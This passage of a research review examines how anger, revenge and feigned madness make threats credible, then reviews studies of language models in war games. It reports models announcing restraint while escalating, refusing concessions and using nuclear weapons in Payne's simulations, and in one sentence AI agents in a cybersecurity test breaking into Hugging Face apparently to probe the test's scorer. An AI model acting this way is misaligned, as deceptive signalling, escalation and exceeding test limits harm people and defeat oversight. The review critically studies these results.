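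Reed and DeScioli conclude that the angry face made a doubtful threat believable, whereas the demand for half was believable already. If the face had worked by frightening people into being generous, it should have raised offers in both cases. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but offers also had less room to rise when the demand was for half, since many people would have offered about that much anyway.

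The actress did not intend to reject anything, so the experiment shows both that people believe angry faces and that a trained person can produce a convincing one on demand. That weakens a theory in which anger works because it is hard to fake. The stakes were also low, since nobody could lose more than a dollar by misjudging her.

Other expressions seem to add credibility too. In one of Reed and DeScioli's games, a scout (again an actress) reported which way some warriors were coming from, and players knew that only a quarter of scouts were honest. She convinced 25 per cent of players with a neutral face and 39 per cent with a frightened one. Fear did not make every claim more believable, since a frightened face did not significantly help a merchant who claimed to have no stolen gold. In another game, people gave more to a player who looked sad about losing her catch of fish, but only when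 they couldn't be sure she had lost it. A leader who looks frightened might similarly convince a rival that he expects an attack and is not planning one.

The results for smiles are more mixed. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players could talk first, those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. Several other studies find that smiles encourage cooperation. Both genuine and put-on smiles predicted cooperation, which is awkward for Frank's theory because a put-on smile should guarantee nothing. People also respond to words that anyone could say. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, note that people known to have broken someone's trust often regain it with promises and apologies that require no sacrifice.

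### Do people carry out their threats?

For threats to deter reliably, people must sometimes carry them out. In half of Dufwenberg and colleagues' 16 sessions, the second player could send the first a short message. Just over half of these messages threatened punishment. First players shared the money in 58 per cent of rounds when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they were not. In the version with a single grab, they shared after 66 per cent of threats and 46 per cent of other messages. When they grabbed instead, second players punished them 43 per cent of the time after threats and 18 per cent after other messages.

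Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that making a threat changes what the person making it expects. Suppose the second player would get $13 if the first shares and $3 if he accepts a grab. If he has made a threat and thinks it will work, he expects $13. In the frustration model, a grab may then make him angry enough to give up his $3 to punish the first player, so making the threat can make it credible. The questionnaires give some support to this, as second players whose messages were mostly threats reported slightly more anger at a grab than the others did.

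But the players chose whether to threaten, and those who did may already have been readier to punish. The players who made threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment. Comparing each player's own rounds removes such lasting differences, and players still punished more often in rounds where they had made a threat. Even so, they may have threatened only when they had already decided to punish.

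The fairest comparison is between sessions with and without messages, because the players did not choose which they were in. Overall, second players punished about 30 per cent of grabs in both. That figure leaves out everyone whose threat worked, so the players' stated plans, which cover every round, are more useful:

| Single-grab version | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment that first players expected | 41% | 60% |
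| Chance of punishment that second players planned | 38% | 45% |

Messages raised the first players' expectations by 19 percentage points but the second players' plans by only 7. The threats seem to have been partly self-fulfilling and partly bluff, and the bluff worked. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on threats, but an opponent who learns from experience might stop believing them.

Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), compared threats with promises. A seller could pay 60 Swedish kronor to create 100, which the buyer then proposed how to divide. If the seller rejected the proposal, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost his 60. When only the seller could send a message, he usually threatened to reject a poor offer, and when only the buyer could, he usually promised a good one.

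| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer (kronor) | Average profit of those who invested (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| Seller | 33 | 64% | 63 | −6 |
| Buyer | 30 | 53% | 70 | 9 |

Threats and promises both seem to have encouraged investment, although the increase with promises may have been due to chance. Buyers always kept their promises, but sellers rarely carried out their threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute the difference to a concern for fairness. A buyer who cares about fairness finds it easy to keep a promise of a fair division. A seller who rejects an offer of 60 kronor ends up 60 behind the buyer, but only 40 behind if he accepts. If he dislikes unequal outcomes, he will be reluctant to carry out a threat to reject the offer.

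This may explain why people punished more readily in Dufwenberg and colleagues' game, where punishment left both players with nothing and so made them equal. Some of the punishment that looks like anger could come from a dislike of inequality. But that does not explain why second players who had expected the first to share were more likely to punish, since the money at stake was the same whatever they had expected. In war, retaliation by a weak country may leave it even worse off relative to its attacker. A dislike of inequality would then make the country's threats less credible, and it would need anger to offset this.

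### When both sides are ready to retaliate

Two sides that can both commit themselves may commit to incompatible demands. In the bargaining example from Fearon's model, both states would accept any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75. If pride makes A refuse anything below 0.70, A gets a better deal. B likewise gains if pride makes it refuse to concede more than 0.55. But if both happen, no share is acceptable to both states, even though neither values fighting.

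Each side may also answer the other's commitment with a stronger one. Pinker describes protesters who lie down on a railway line to stop a train. The company tells the driver to set the train moving slowly, jump off and walk beside it, so that he can no longer stop it and the protesters have to scramble away. Next time the protesters handcuff themselves to the track, and the company sends a short-sighted driver, who may not see them in time to stop.

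In the deterrence game, a defender's anger can fail to deter an attack if the challenger is prone to anger too. The defender's retaliation cost the challenger 9 and the defender 4. Suppose the challenger would now hit back, costing the defender 9 and himself 4. A defender who retaliates then ends up with −7 instead of 2. The 5 he gains from satisfying his anger no longer makes up for the loss, so he yields. The challenger knows this and attacks, as he would have attacked a calm defender. Similarly, when Nikiforakis let people avenge a punishment, cooperative people became less willing to punish.

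The defender can restore deterrence only if his anger is worth more than 13 to him, or if it stops him from thinking about the reply. But an accident then does much more damage. The next table assumes that with every further blow, the target loses 9 and the side that strikes loses 4.

| Blows after an accidental attack | Defender ends up with | His anger pays only if the chance of an accident is below |
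|---|---|---|
| 1 (the defender retaliates) | 2 | 50% |
| 2 (the challenger hits back) | −7 | 24% |
| 3 | −11 | 19% |
| 4 | −20 | 13% |

A calm defender would get 6. With a 30 per cent chance of an accident, an angry defender gets 7.6 on average if the challenger accepts punishment, but 4.9 if the challenger hits back once.

A threat can also anger the person who hears it. Suppose the first player in Dufwenberg and colleagues' game expected to get $17 by grabbing, but after a threat the most he can expect is $7, from sharing. If he is prone enough to anger, he will grab out of frustration, even though he expects to end up with nothing. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that this cannot be an equilibrium in which both players act predictably, because a second player who expects defiance is not frustrated by it and so has no wish to punish it. In their experiment, threats on balance made first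 players more willing to share.

The proof depends on both players predicting each other correctly, and governments in a crisis often don't. One may be surprised by a threat and the other by the refusal to give in, so both are angry. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues found that provocation could increase Chinese support for force, which suggests that the public can react this way too.

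## Revenge and feigned madness in nuclear deterrence

A country destroyed by a nuclear attack may have nothing left to protect, unlike most defenders who fight back. Its submarines could still fire, but that would kill millions of people and save none of its own. An attacker who works this out should expect no retaliation, so the threat of it should deter nobody. Yet nuclear powers rely on this threat for their security, which raises the question of why anyone would believe it.

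Early strategists accepted that the answer had to involve something other than calculation. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect a country to be "vindictive and irrational" if he attacks. The political scientist Zagare (2023), who quotes Brodie, objects that this treats the same country as rational when others are deterring it and irrational when it is deterring others.

### The argument from revenge

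McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that a desire for revenge makes the threat believable. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who have suffered a grave harm want to make the offender suffer. They want this for the satisfaction they expect from it, whether or not it prevents anything, and the desire can override their concern about the cost.
2. Everyone recognises this desire in everyone else, without having to reason it out.
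3. A leader who is thinking of destroying a country therefore expects the survivors to retaliate, even though they would gain nothing.
4. This expectation holds him back.

The argument partly answers Zagare, because the same person can weigh costs carefully before an attack and want revenge after one. But the prospect of revenge deters an attack only if the potential attacker has nothing of his own to avenge. McDermott and colleagues themselves believe that many apparently preemptive attacks are really revenge by a state that thinks others have unfairly withheld status or other benefits. If so, the desire for revenge can cause a first strike as well as deter one.

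The evidence is strongest for the first step. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the tendency goes back at least 5 to 7 million years, to an ancestor they shared with humans. Brain studies have found activity in regions associated with reward when people consider retaliating. But McDermott and colleagues distinguish revenge from proportionate punishment, which they call negative reciprocity. Anger drives this punishment, and an acknowledgement from the offender can end it. In their account, revenge comes from hatred, tends to be disproportionate, and ends only when the target suffers. They cite an experiment by Halperin and others on the Arab-Israeli conflict, in which anger made people more willing to compromise and hatred made them less so.

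This distinction limits what we can learn about nuclear war from other experiments. The people in Gollwitzer's raffle experiment, who were satisfied only when the offender acknowledged his fault, seem to have felt the milder emotion. After their own country had been destroyed, whoever had the authority to order a strike on the enemy's cities would need to feel the stronger one.

McDermott and colleagues offer no data of their own for the second step. They say several times that few people doubt a country would retaliate. That may be true, but people could expect retaliation for reasons other than revenge. McDermott and colleagues allow for this themselves when they say that policymakers need not be hateful as long as the policy itself promises automatic, irreversible and disproportionate retaliation.

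It also describes arrangements such as giving field commanders authority to fire, or the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic retaliation, as psychologically redundant. This overlooks the possibility that survivors who want revenge will be unable to fire, because the attack has killed the leaders who could give the order or cut them off from their forces. Such arrangements could therefore be useful even if everybody wanted revenge.

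### Other reasons to expect a reply

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" does not depend on a desire for revenge. A government that would never deliberately choose a catastrophe can still create a risk that events will get out of hand. An attacker has to consider what frightened crews with broken communications might do, and cannot remove that risk by proving that retaliation would be pointless.

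Military routine is another reason. Officers train to carry out orders, and may do so without hating anyone. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) argues that they would also have good reason to obey. They would know even less about the attack than their commander, whose aims they largely share, and his orders would offer their only hope of acting together.

Lewis goes further and rejects the puzzle's starting point. He finds it preposterous that anyone could know, just after a nuclear attack, that retaliation would serve no purpose but vengeance. The commander-in-chief would not know how much of the country had survived, how many weapons the enemy still had, or which way the wind was carrying the fallout. A counterattack might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired or persuade the enemy to stop, but it might also provoke a worse attack. Lewis thinks it could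 be right to take that gamble, and that its prospect is frightening enough to deter.

This is a strong objection, because the puzzle depends on a certainty that real leaders would not have. It is less convincing for an attack so complete that no reply could plausibly help. Lewis agrees that an all-out salvo in response to such an attack could only be vengeance, but doubts that anyone could recognise the attack for what it was while it was happening. He also notes that an enemy can't rule out that a country would do worse when angry than it had planned.

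Finally, an attacker may be unwilling to accept even a small chance of ruin. If he would gain 1 without retaliation and lose 100 with it, attacking makes sense only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 1 per cent.

These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that survivors would fire out of revenge, a 20 per cent chance that routine would produce a reply, and a 10 per cent chance that confusion would. If these chances are independent, the probability of some reply is 42 per cent. Without revenge, it falls to 28 per cent, still far more than enough to deter the attacker.

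Deterrence could depend on revenge when less is at stake. If the attacker would lose only twice what he hoped to gain, he would be deterred only if he thought the chance of a reply was at least 33 per cent, and the other two causes would no longer be enough. An attack on a distant ally might be such a case. But McDermott and colleagues recognise that revenge is least dependable there, because people have less desire to avenge foreigners. They suggest that this partly explains why governments station small forces on an ally's territory. The troops could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make the country that sent them want revenge.

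### What could separate the explanations

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them predict it. The presence of troops abroad cannot show this either, because fighting that involves them could get out of control even if no one wanted revenge.

Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different things. If revenge matters most, attackers should expect a stronger reply to the destruction of a city than to a strike on remote missile silos that kills few people, even when both do the same military damage. If retaliation is routine, it could follow either attack. An experiment could tell players that the decision to retaliate belonged to a bereaved survivor, an officer following orders or a random device, while keeping the stated probability of retaliation the same. If the survivor deterred no better than the random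 device, deterrence would depend on the probability. Another test could ask players to estimate the probability instead of stating it, which would show whether people expect revenge, as the second step of the argument requires.

The desire for revenge may also depend on whom people blame. McDermott and colleagues report that people are more likely to blame a whole group for one member's act if the group seems united. An attack by a dictator with unwilling subjects should then provoke less desire to destroy his cities than an attack by a popular government. Lewis made a related moral argument during the Cold War, that vengeance on Moscow would fall mostly on victims of the Soviet regime. If attackers expected the same retaliation whatever kind of government they led, that would count against revenge as the reason they expect it.

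Historical evidence is harder to interpret. Lewis points out that the American nuclear threat of the late 1940s was tiny by the standards of 1984, yet he believes it deterred Stalin. This suggests that a threat can deter without being one of total destruction, but Stalin may not have wanted to attack anyway. Records of governments that considered attacking and decided against it would be more useful, particularly if officials wrote down why they expected retaliation.

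Evidence of public anger, such as Stein's work on vengeful publics, is more relevant to limited wars than to the second-strike puzzle. McDermott and colleagues describe how the destruction of the American warship Maine in 1898 helped push President McKinley into war with Spain, although investigators found no direct evidence that Spain was responsible. Americans also had economic interests in Cuba, so revenge was not the only motive. A public needs time to pressure its leaders, but after a massive nuclear attack, the decision to retaliate might belong to a few people who could not consult anyone.

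### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asks whether a government could make a sincere threat if it concluded that nothing else would protect it. In his example, leaks or spies would expose a bluff, so a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. The intention would very probably work. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

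Kavka argues that it would be right to form the intention to retaliate, because this would probably prevent an enormous wrong at a small risk of having to retaliate, but that it would still be wrong to actually retaliate. This conflicts with the common view that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act. Kavka replies that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas this one affects other people directly and, if it succeeds, ensures that the act never happens. *Deterrence and Deontology* also rejects the argument that the intention behind nuclear deterrence makes it immoral, though it holds that there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

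A second difficulty is that a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Pledging to retaliate does not remove those reasons. A vengeful leader can form the intention, because he wants to punish terrible wrongs however much others suffer. The good leader could give control to vengeful people or to a machine. Or he could try to change his own values until he cared more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka calls this self-corruption and argues that it might be morally right. By the same reasoning, a government already vengeful enough to deter an attack might do wrong by reforming itself.

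Kavka concedes that few real situations meet his conditions, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working. Nuclear deterrence might be an exception if, as some strategists claimed, only a sincere intention to retaliate can deter an attack.

David Gauthier at first defended carrying out the threat of nuclear retaliation. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's 1984 argument that it is rational for a government to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so serves its aims best. Since no one can rationally intend an irrational act, Gauthier concluded that retaliation must be rational too, even though it does only harm once deterrence has failed.

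The philosopher Mark Vorobej reversed this argument. He argued that the best intention before an attack is to retaliate, but the best intention afterwards is not to. A rational government can foresee this change, so it cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. Lewis judged the two acts separately and saw no contradiction in saying that it could be right to form the intention today and wrong to retaliate tomorrow. This seems the simplest answer to what is right, but it doesn't explain how a government that knew both things could form the intention.

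In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of such threats. His new test was whether carrying out a commitment leaves someone better off than if he had never made it. A farmer who promised to help with his neighbour's harvest passes the test if the neighbour has already helped with his, because he has gained more from that help than he will lose by returning it. A farmer whose threat has failed does not pass, because he would have done better to say nothing, and carrying out the threat would leave him even worse off.

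MacIntosh (2022) summarises the later theory as accepting assurances but not threats. The theory allows one important exception. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. If the policy has gained the firm 30 by discouraging price cuts, and retaliating once costs 8, the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. Gauthier does not extend the exception to what he calls an "apocalyptic threat", because anyone who carried it out would lose more than the policy could ever have gained them. He concludes that a rational person cannot sincerely make one.

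On Gauthier's later view, a calm government cannot sincerely threaten retaliation that would bring utter disaster on itself. MacIntosh thinks it can, if it first acquires different preferences. Since wanting to retaliate would protect the country, the government has reason to start wanting it, and retaliation would then serve its new aims. This is close to self-corruption, but without the moral criticism. It also resembles the evolutionary explanation of revenge, except that people got the desire from natural selection rather than by choice. A government that lacks the desire may be unable to acquire it, even if having it would be useful.

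### Nixon's madman

President Richard Nixon hoped to benefit from such a temper by pretending to have one. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled Nixon explaining what he called the "Madman theory" during a walk on a beach. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war. His staff would let them know that he was obsessed with Communism, had his hand on the nuclear button and could not be restrained when angry. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

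McDermott and colleagues, who quote Haldeman's account, say the strategy did not appear to work. Ho Chi Minh died in 1969, and the two sides did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973. Haldeman published his story in a memoir in 1978, so it is better evidence of what Nixon hoped to achieve than of what the North Vietnamese believed. We also cannot tell from a single failure whether the North Vietnamese saw through the act or believed it and still refused to give in.

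They had reason to be suspicious, because a calm president would have wanted to send the same message. His later behaviour would also have shown that he was pretending. An opponent might start with a 30 per cent belief that a leader is mad, and think that a mad leader would use extreme force in half of all crises while a calm one never would. After one crisis without extreme force, the opponent's belief should fall to about 18 per cent, and after a second to about 10 per cent. A leader who is only pretending must either let his reputation fade or do something dangerous to maintain it.

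Even a convincing performance can fail. To make an opponent give in, a leader has to threaten to attack if the opponent refuses and also promise not to attack if he agrees. A reputation for madness helps with the threat but makes the promise less believable. Suppose that giving in would cost the opponent 30 and suffering an attack would cost him 100:

| How the opponent sees the leader | Chance of attack if he refuses | Chance of attack if he gives in | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of giving in |
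|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 0% | 10 | 30 |
| Angry but controlled | 50% | 5% | 50 | 35 |
| Out of control | 80% | 60% | 80 | 90 |

The opponent gives in only to the angry but controlled leader. He takes the uncontrolled leader's threat more seriously, but giving in to that leader would make him only a little safer. In this example, he gives in only if doing so reduces the chance of an attack by more than 30 percentage points. If he lost 60 by giving in, instead of 30, he would refuse all three leaders. North Vietnam, which was fighting to unify the country under its rule, may have seen the choice that way.

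Nixon's message needed to suggest that he was obsessed only with ending the war, not that he had lost all self-control. An opponent might trust an obsessed leader to stop once the war ended. A leader with no self-control might attack anyway, so an opponent would have little reason to trust his promises, including any he made in a peace agreement. An opponent who expects an attack whatever he does may also decide that striking first is safer.

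## What changes when decision-makers lack emotions

A leader who pretends to be mad will find it hard to keep up the act, and one who really is furious may start a war he later regrets. An agent with no temper seems to avoid both problems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists the ability to generate ideas "without human bias or emotion" among the military advantages of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The argument that this would make for peace is that some wars happen because leaders are angry, humiliated or bent on revenge, and AI agents feel none of this, so the disputes they handle should end in war less often.

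The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots on the battlefield need not act from rage or panic, as soldiers sometimes do, and that a robot with no life to protect can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, while a robot could wait and risk being hit. But Arkin's argument is about how to fight a war, not whether to start one, and it depends on the robot being expendable. A state is not expendable, and an agent advising a government will normally have instructions to protect the state. The agent then has the same reason to strike first as a frightened minister, even though it feels no fear.

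For some wars, the argument from absent emotions is right. In the earlier bargaining example, a value of 0.30 for fighting itself was enough to make A refuse everything B would offer. Without that value, the two could settle again. An agent also brings no family quarrels or lost elections into a negotiation, and does not need time to calm down. Kennedy favoured bombing Cuba at first and had days to change his mind. In a crisis that left only an hour to decide, a calm adviser could matter a great deal. (Training may give models something that works like anger, which would undercut the argument from the start. Suppose for now that it doesn't.)

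### Fighting without a grievance

Fearon explains war mainly by private information and commitment problems. Neither depends on emotion, so both apply to AI agents too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which each side risks being attacked first. In each period, the players choose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games of every version of the game.

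| Version | Games ending in war | Average number of peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |

Revenge cannot explain any of these wars, because the first attack ends the game and nobody has a past wrong to avenge. In the basic version, almost every war began in the first period. The models' written reasoning for that period was split between striking first as a precaution and trying to cooperate. Knowing how many periods the game will last makes war more likely, because in the tenth and last period attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does. Holding back in the ninth period therefore gains a player nothing, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Messages between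 players reduced the number of wars, even though the messages were not binding.

Some of the attacks may have been made for gain rather than as a precaution, since the instructions ranked a one-sided attack as the best outcome. People who played Simunovic and colleagues' strike game could not make money by pressing the button, so we can't conclude from these numbers that models are more aggressive than students. But the results show that players can fight regularly with no quarrel between them.

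AI agents have also done harm with no sign of a grudge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved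 at once, choosing from 30 options that Payne ranked from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The models were shown descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight concessions, which included proposing a ceasefire and making a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. In a real crisis, that would be a larger concession than a symbolic gesture, so the finding partly reflects which actions Payne counted as concessions.

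The models often reasoned about credibility. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Claude referred to credibility 9.2 times per game on average, compared with 6.8 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5.2. An agent that can't be hurt by insults still has a reason to retaliate or defend its rank if it wants the benefits of a reputation.

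But Payne's instructions had already given the models this reason. In one scenario, allies had said that "backing down or appearing weak will trigger a reassessment of security commitments". One leader's profile described him as image-conscious, and the other's said he had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. The models may have been repeating their instructions. Payne replies that they all received the same profiles and scenarios yet behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the instructions didn't cause the differences between the models, but they could still have caused what the models had in common, including the refusal to concede.

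The models also misled one another, so they were bargaining with private information. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions went further than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

### When restraint loses

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with deadlines | Took an action ranked 450 or above | Full nuclear wars |
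|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2 (both by accident) |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games against other models, although it often recognised what they were doing. It was in the same position as the calm defender in the deterrence game. It behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In one, a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

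Whether GPT-5.2's restraint failed depends on the goal. It lost territory, but when it played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. If none of the three models has emotions, the absence of emotions cannot explain both results. Two restrained agents can keep the peace, but a restrained agent facing an aggressive opponent may have to choose between losing and fighting.

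### Checking the 95 per cent

Payne gives 95 per cent in one place as the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in another as the share with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives both.

Both figures could be correct, since each would mean 20 games out of 21. The second can't be higher, because GPT-5.2's game against itself never got past signalling. But it covers every action ranked at 450 or above, including two threats of a strategic strike, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games in which nobody later used one, then nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 games out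 of 21, or 81 per cent.

A game also counts if one side crossed the line just once. The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level no more than 11 per cent of the time. It also objects to Payne's rule for accidents. Once a side had reached the nuclear options, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder by accident, and accidents never made an action milder. Two of the three full nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

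Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, including mere signals, for which he could observe their next move. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary for general readers, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* both apply this deterrence figure to the use of tactical weapons. His paper gives lower figures for that, 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 turns out of 28) in another. It is also unclear what to compare these figures with. If opponents de-escalated just as often after conventional attacks, for example, going nuclear made no difference.

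### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that escalated further took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their escalation scores, and territory decided the winner. Against an opponent launching a full conventional assault (80), a limited nuclear strike (450) created a gap of 370 in favour of the side that used it, while any concession created a gap in the opponent's favour.

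Fearon's bargaining range depends on war harming both sides. Payne's game wore down each side's forces, but the final score didn't count dead civilians or ruined cities. For a player who cared only about that score, there was no bargaining range, and conceding meant losing. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about what calm agents would do when a settlement could benefit both sides. It's still worrying that the models mostly played for territory, since Payne had reminded them how devastating nuclear war would be and they were free to take that into account.

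Some scenarios were worded almost as requests to use nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate GPT-5.2's response to the deadline from its response to the rest of the message.

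Payne also gave the models a record of their opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent had taken a nuclear action far beyond what it had announced, the record of that betrayal lasted longer, losing about 15 per cent of its remaining weight each turn, so that a fifth was left after ten turns. Good conduct left no such lasting record. Payne designed this rule to imitate human memory. It worked a little like a grudge, which partly made up for the resentment the models may have been incapable of feeling.

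League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals in such games matter more than the models. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, whose AI players could set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

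Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why GPT-5.2, which was presumably trained on much of the same literature, was so restrained in the open-ended games. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying only the goals and the form of the moves, which would help to separate these explanations.

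### The loss of fear and compassion

An agent without anger presumably has no fear either, and fear may have helped to prevent war over Cuba. Payne raises this possibility because his models expressed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war and usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools. In Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao says the problem may go beyond a lack of emotion, and that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them".

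Compassion restrains people too. An officer who pictures the families in a target city may object to an order to destroy it. An agent that feels no pity will object only if its training or instructions give it a reason. When the American military replaced some human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Emery that gives the usual explanation, which is that the computers had no moral values or empathy. Those programs were far simpler than today's language models, and their designers may just have given them goals that nuclear weapons served well.

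GPT-5.2's conduct is some evidence that restraint does not require emotion. Even when it escalated, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, and it never chose full nuclear war. Payne suspects that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. He uses this hypothesis mainly to explain restraint, though Panda and Reddie describe it as being about escalation. Outsiders cannot check the hypothesis because OpenAI has not released the training details. GPT-5.2's restraint also broke down under a deadline, though a frightened person's might have too.

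Payne did not have people play his game. Doing so could help show whether fear makes the difference, but the result would not be conclusive, because players in a wargame know that nobody will die. If people conceded more often than the models, they might be afraid of nuclear war, or they might think that a sensible leader would give way. Comparing players who had seen realistic accounts of a nuclear attack with players who had not would help.

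### Comparisons with human players

Lamparth and colleagues gave people and models the same war game, though the models are now several generations old. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a confrontation between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. (The abstract of the published version of *Human vs. Machine* gives the number as 107.) The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six people facing the same decisions.

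GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a loose test of agreement, since a small sample can hide real differences. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Payne summarises this study as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, which is too strong for such a mixed result.

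The simulated discussions were also strangely harmonious. Real advisers argue, which can expose a bad plan. If one model plays all the advisers and they agree at once, a government loses this check, whether or not human advisers would have argued in anger.

In another experiment from 2024, by Rivera and colleagues, several models each ran eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, with no human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that all the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, even when the starting scenario was neutral.

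More recent work gives a less alarming picture. For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay ran hundreds of simulations of American strategy in detailed scenarios, including a war with China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war, their use tended to stay limited, and the most common results were stalemate, a pause or further bargaining. Keay says he reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. But he had given the model lessons from wargames and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) evaluates an AI adversary in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. She thinks this role has received far less attention than AI as an aid to human judgement.

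### Calm agents serving angry people

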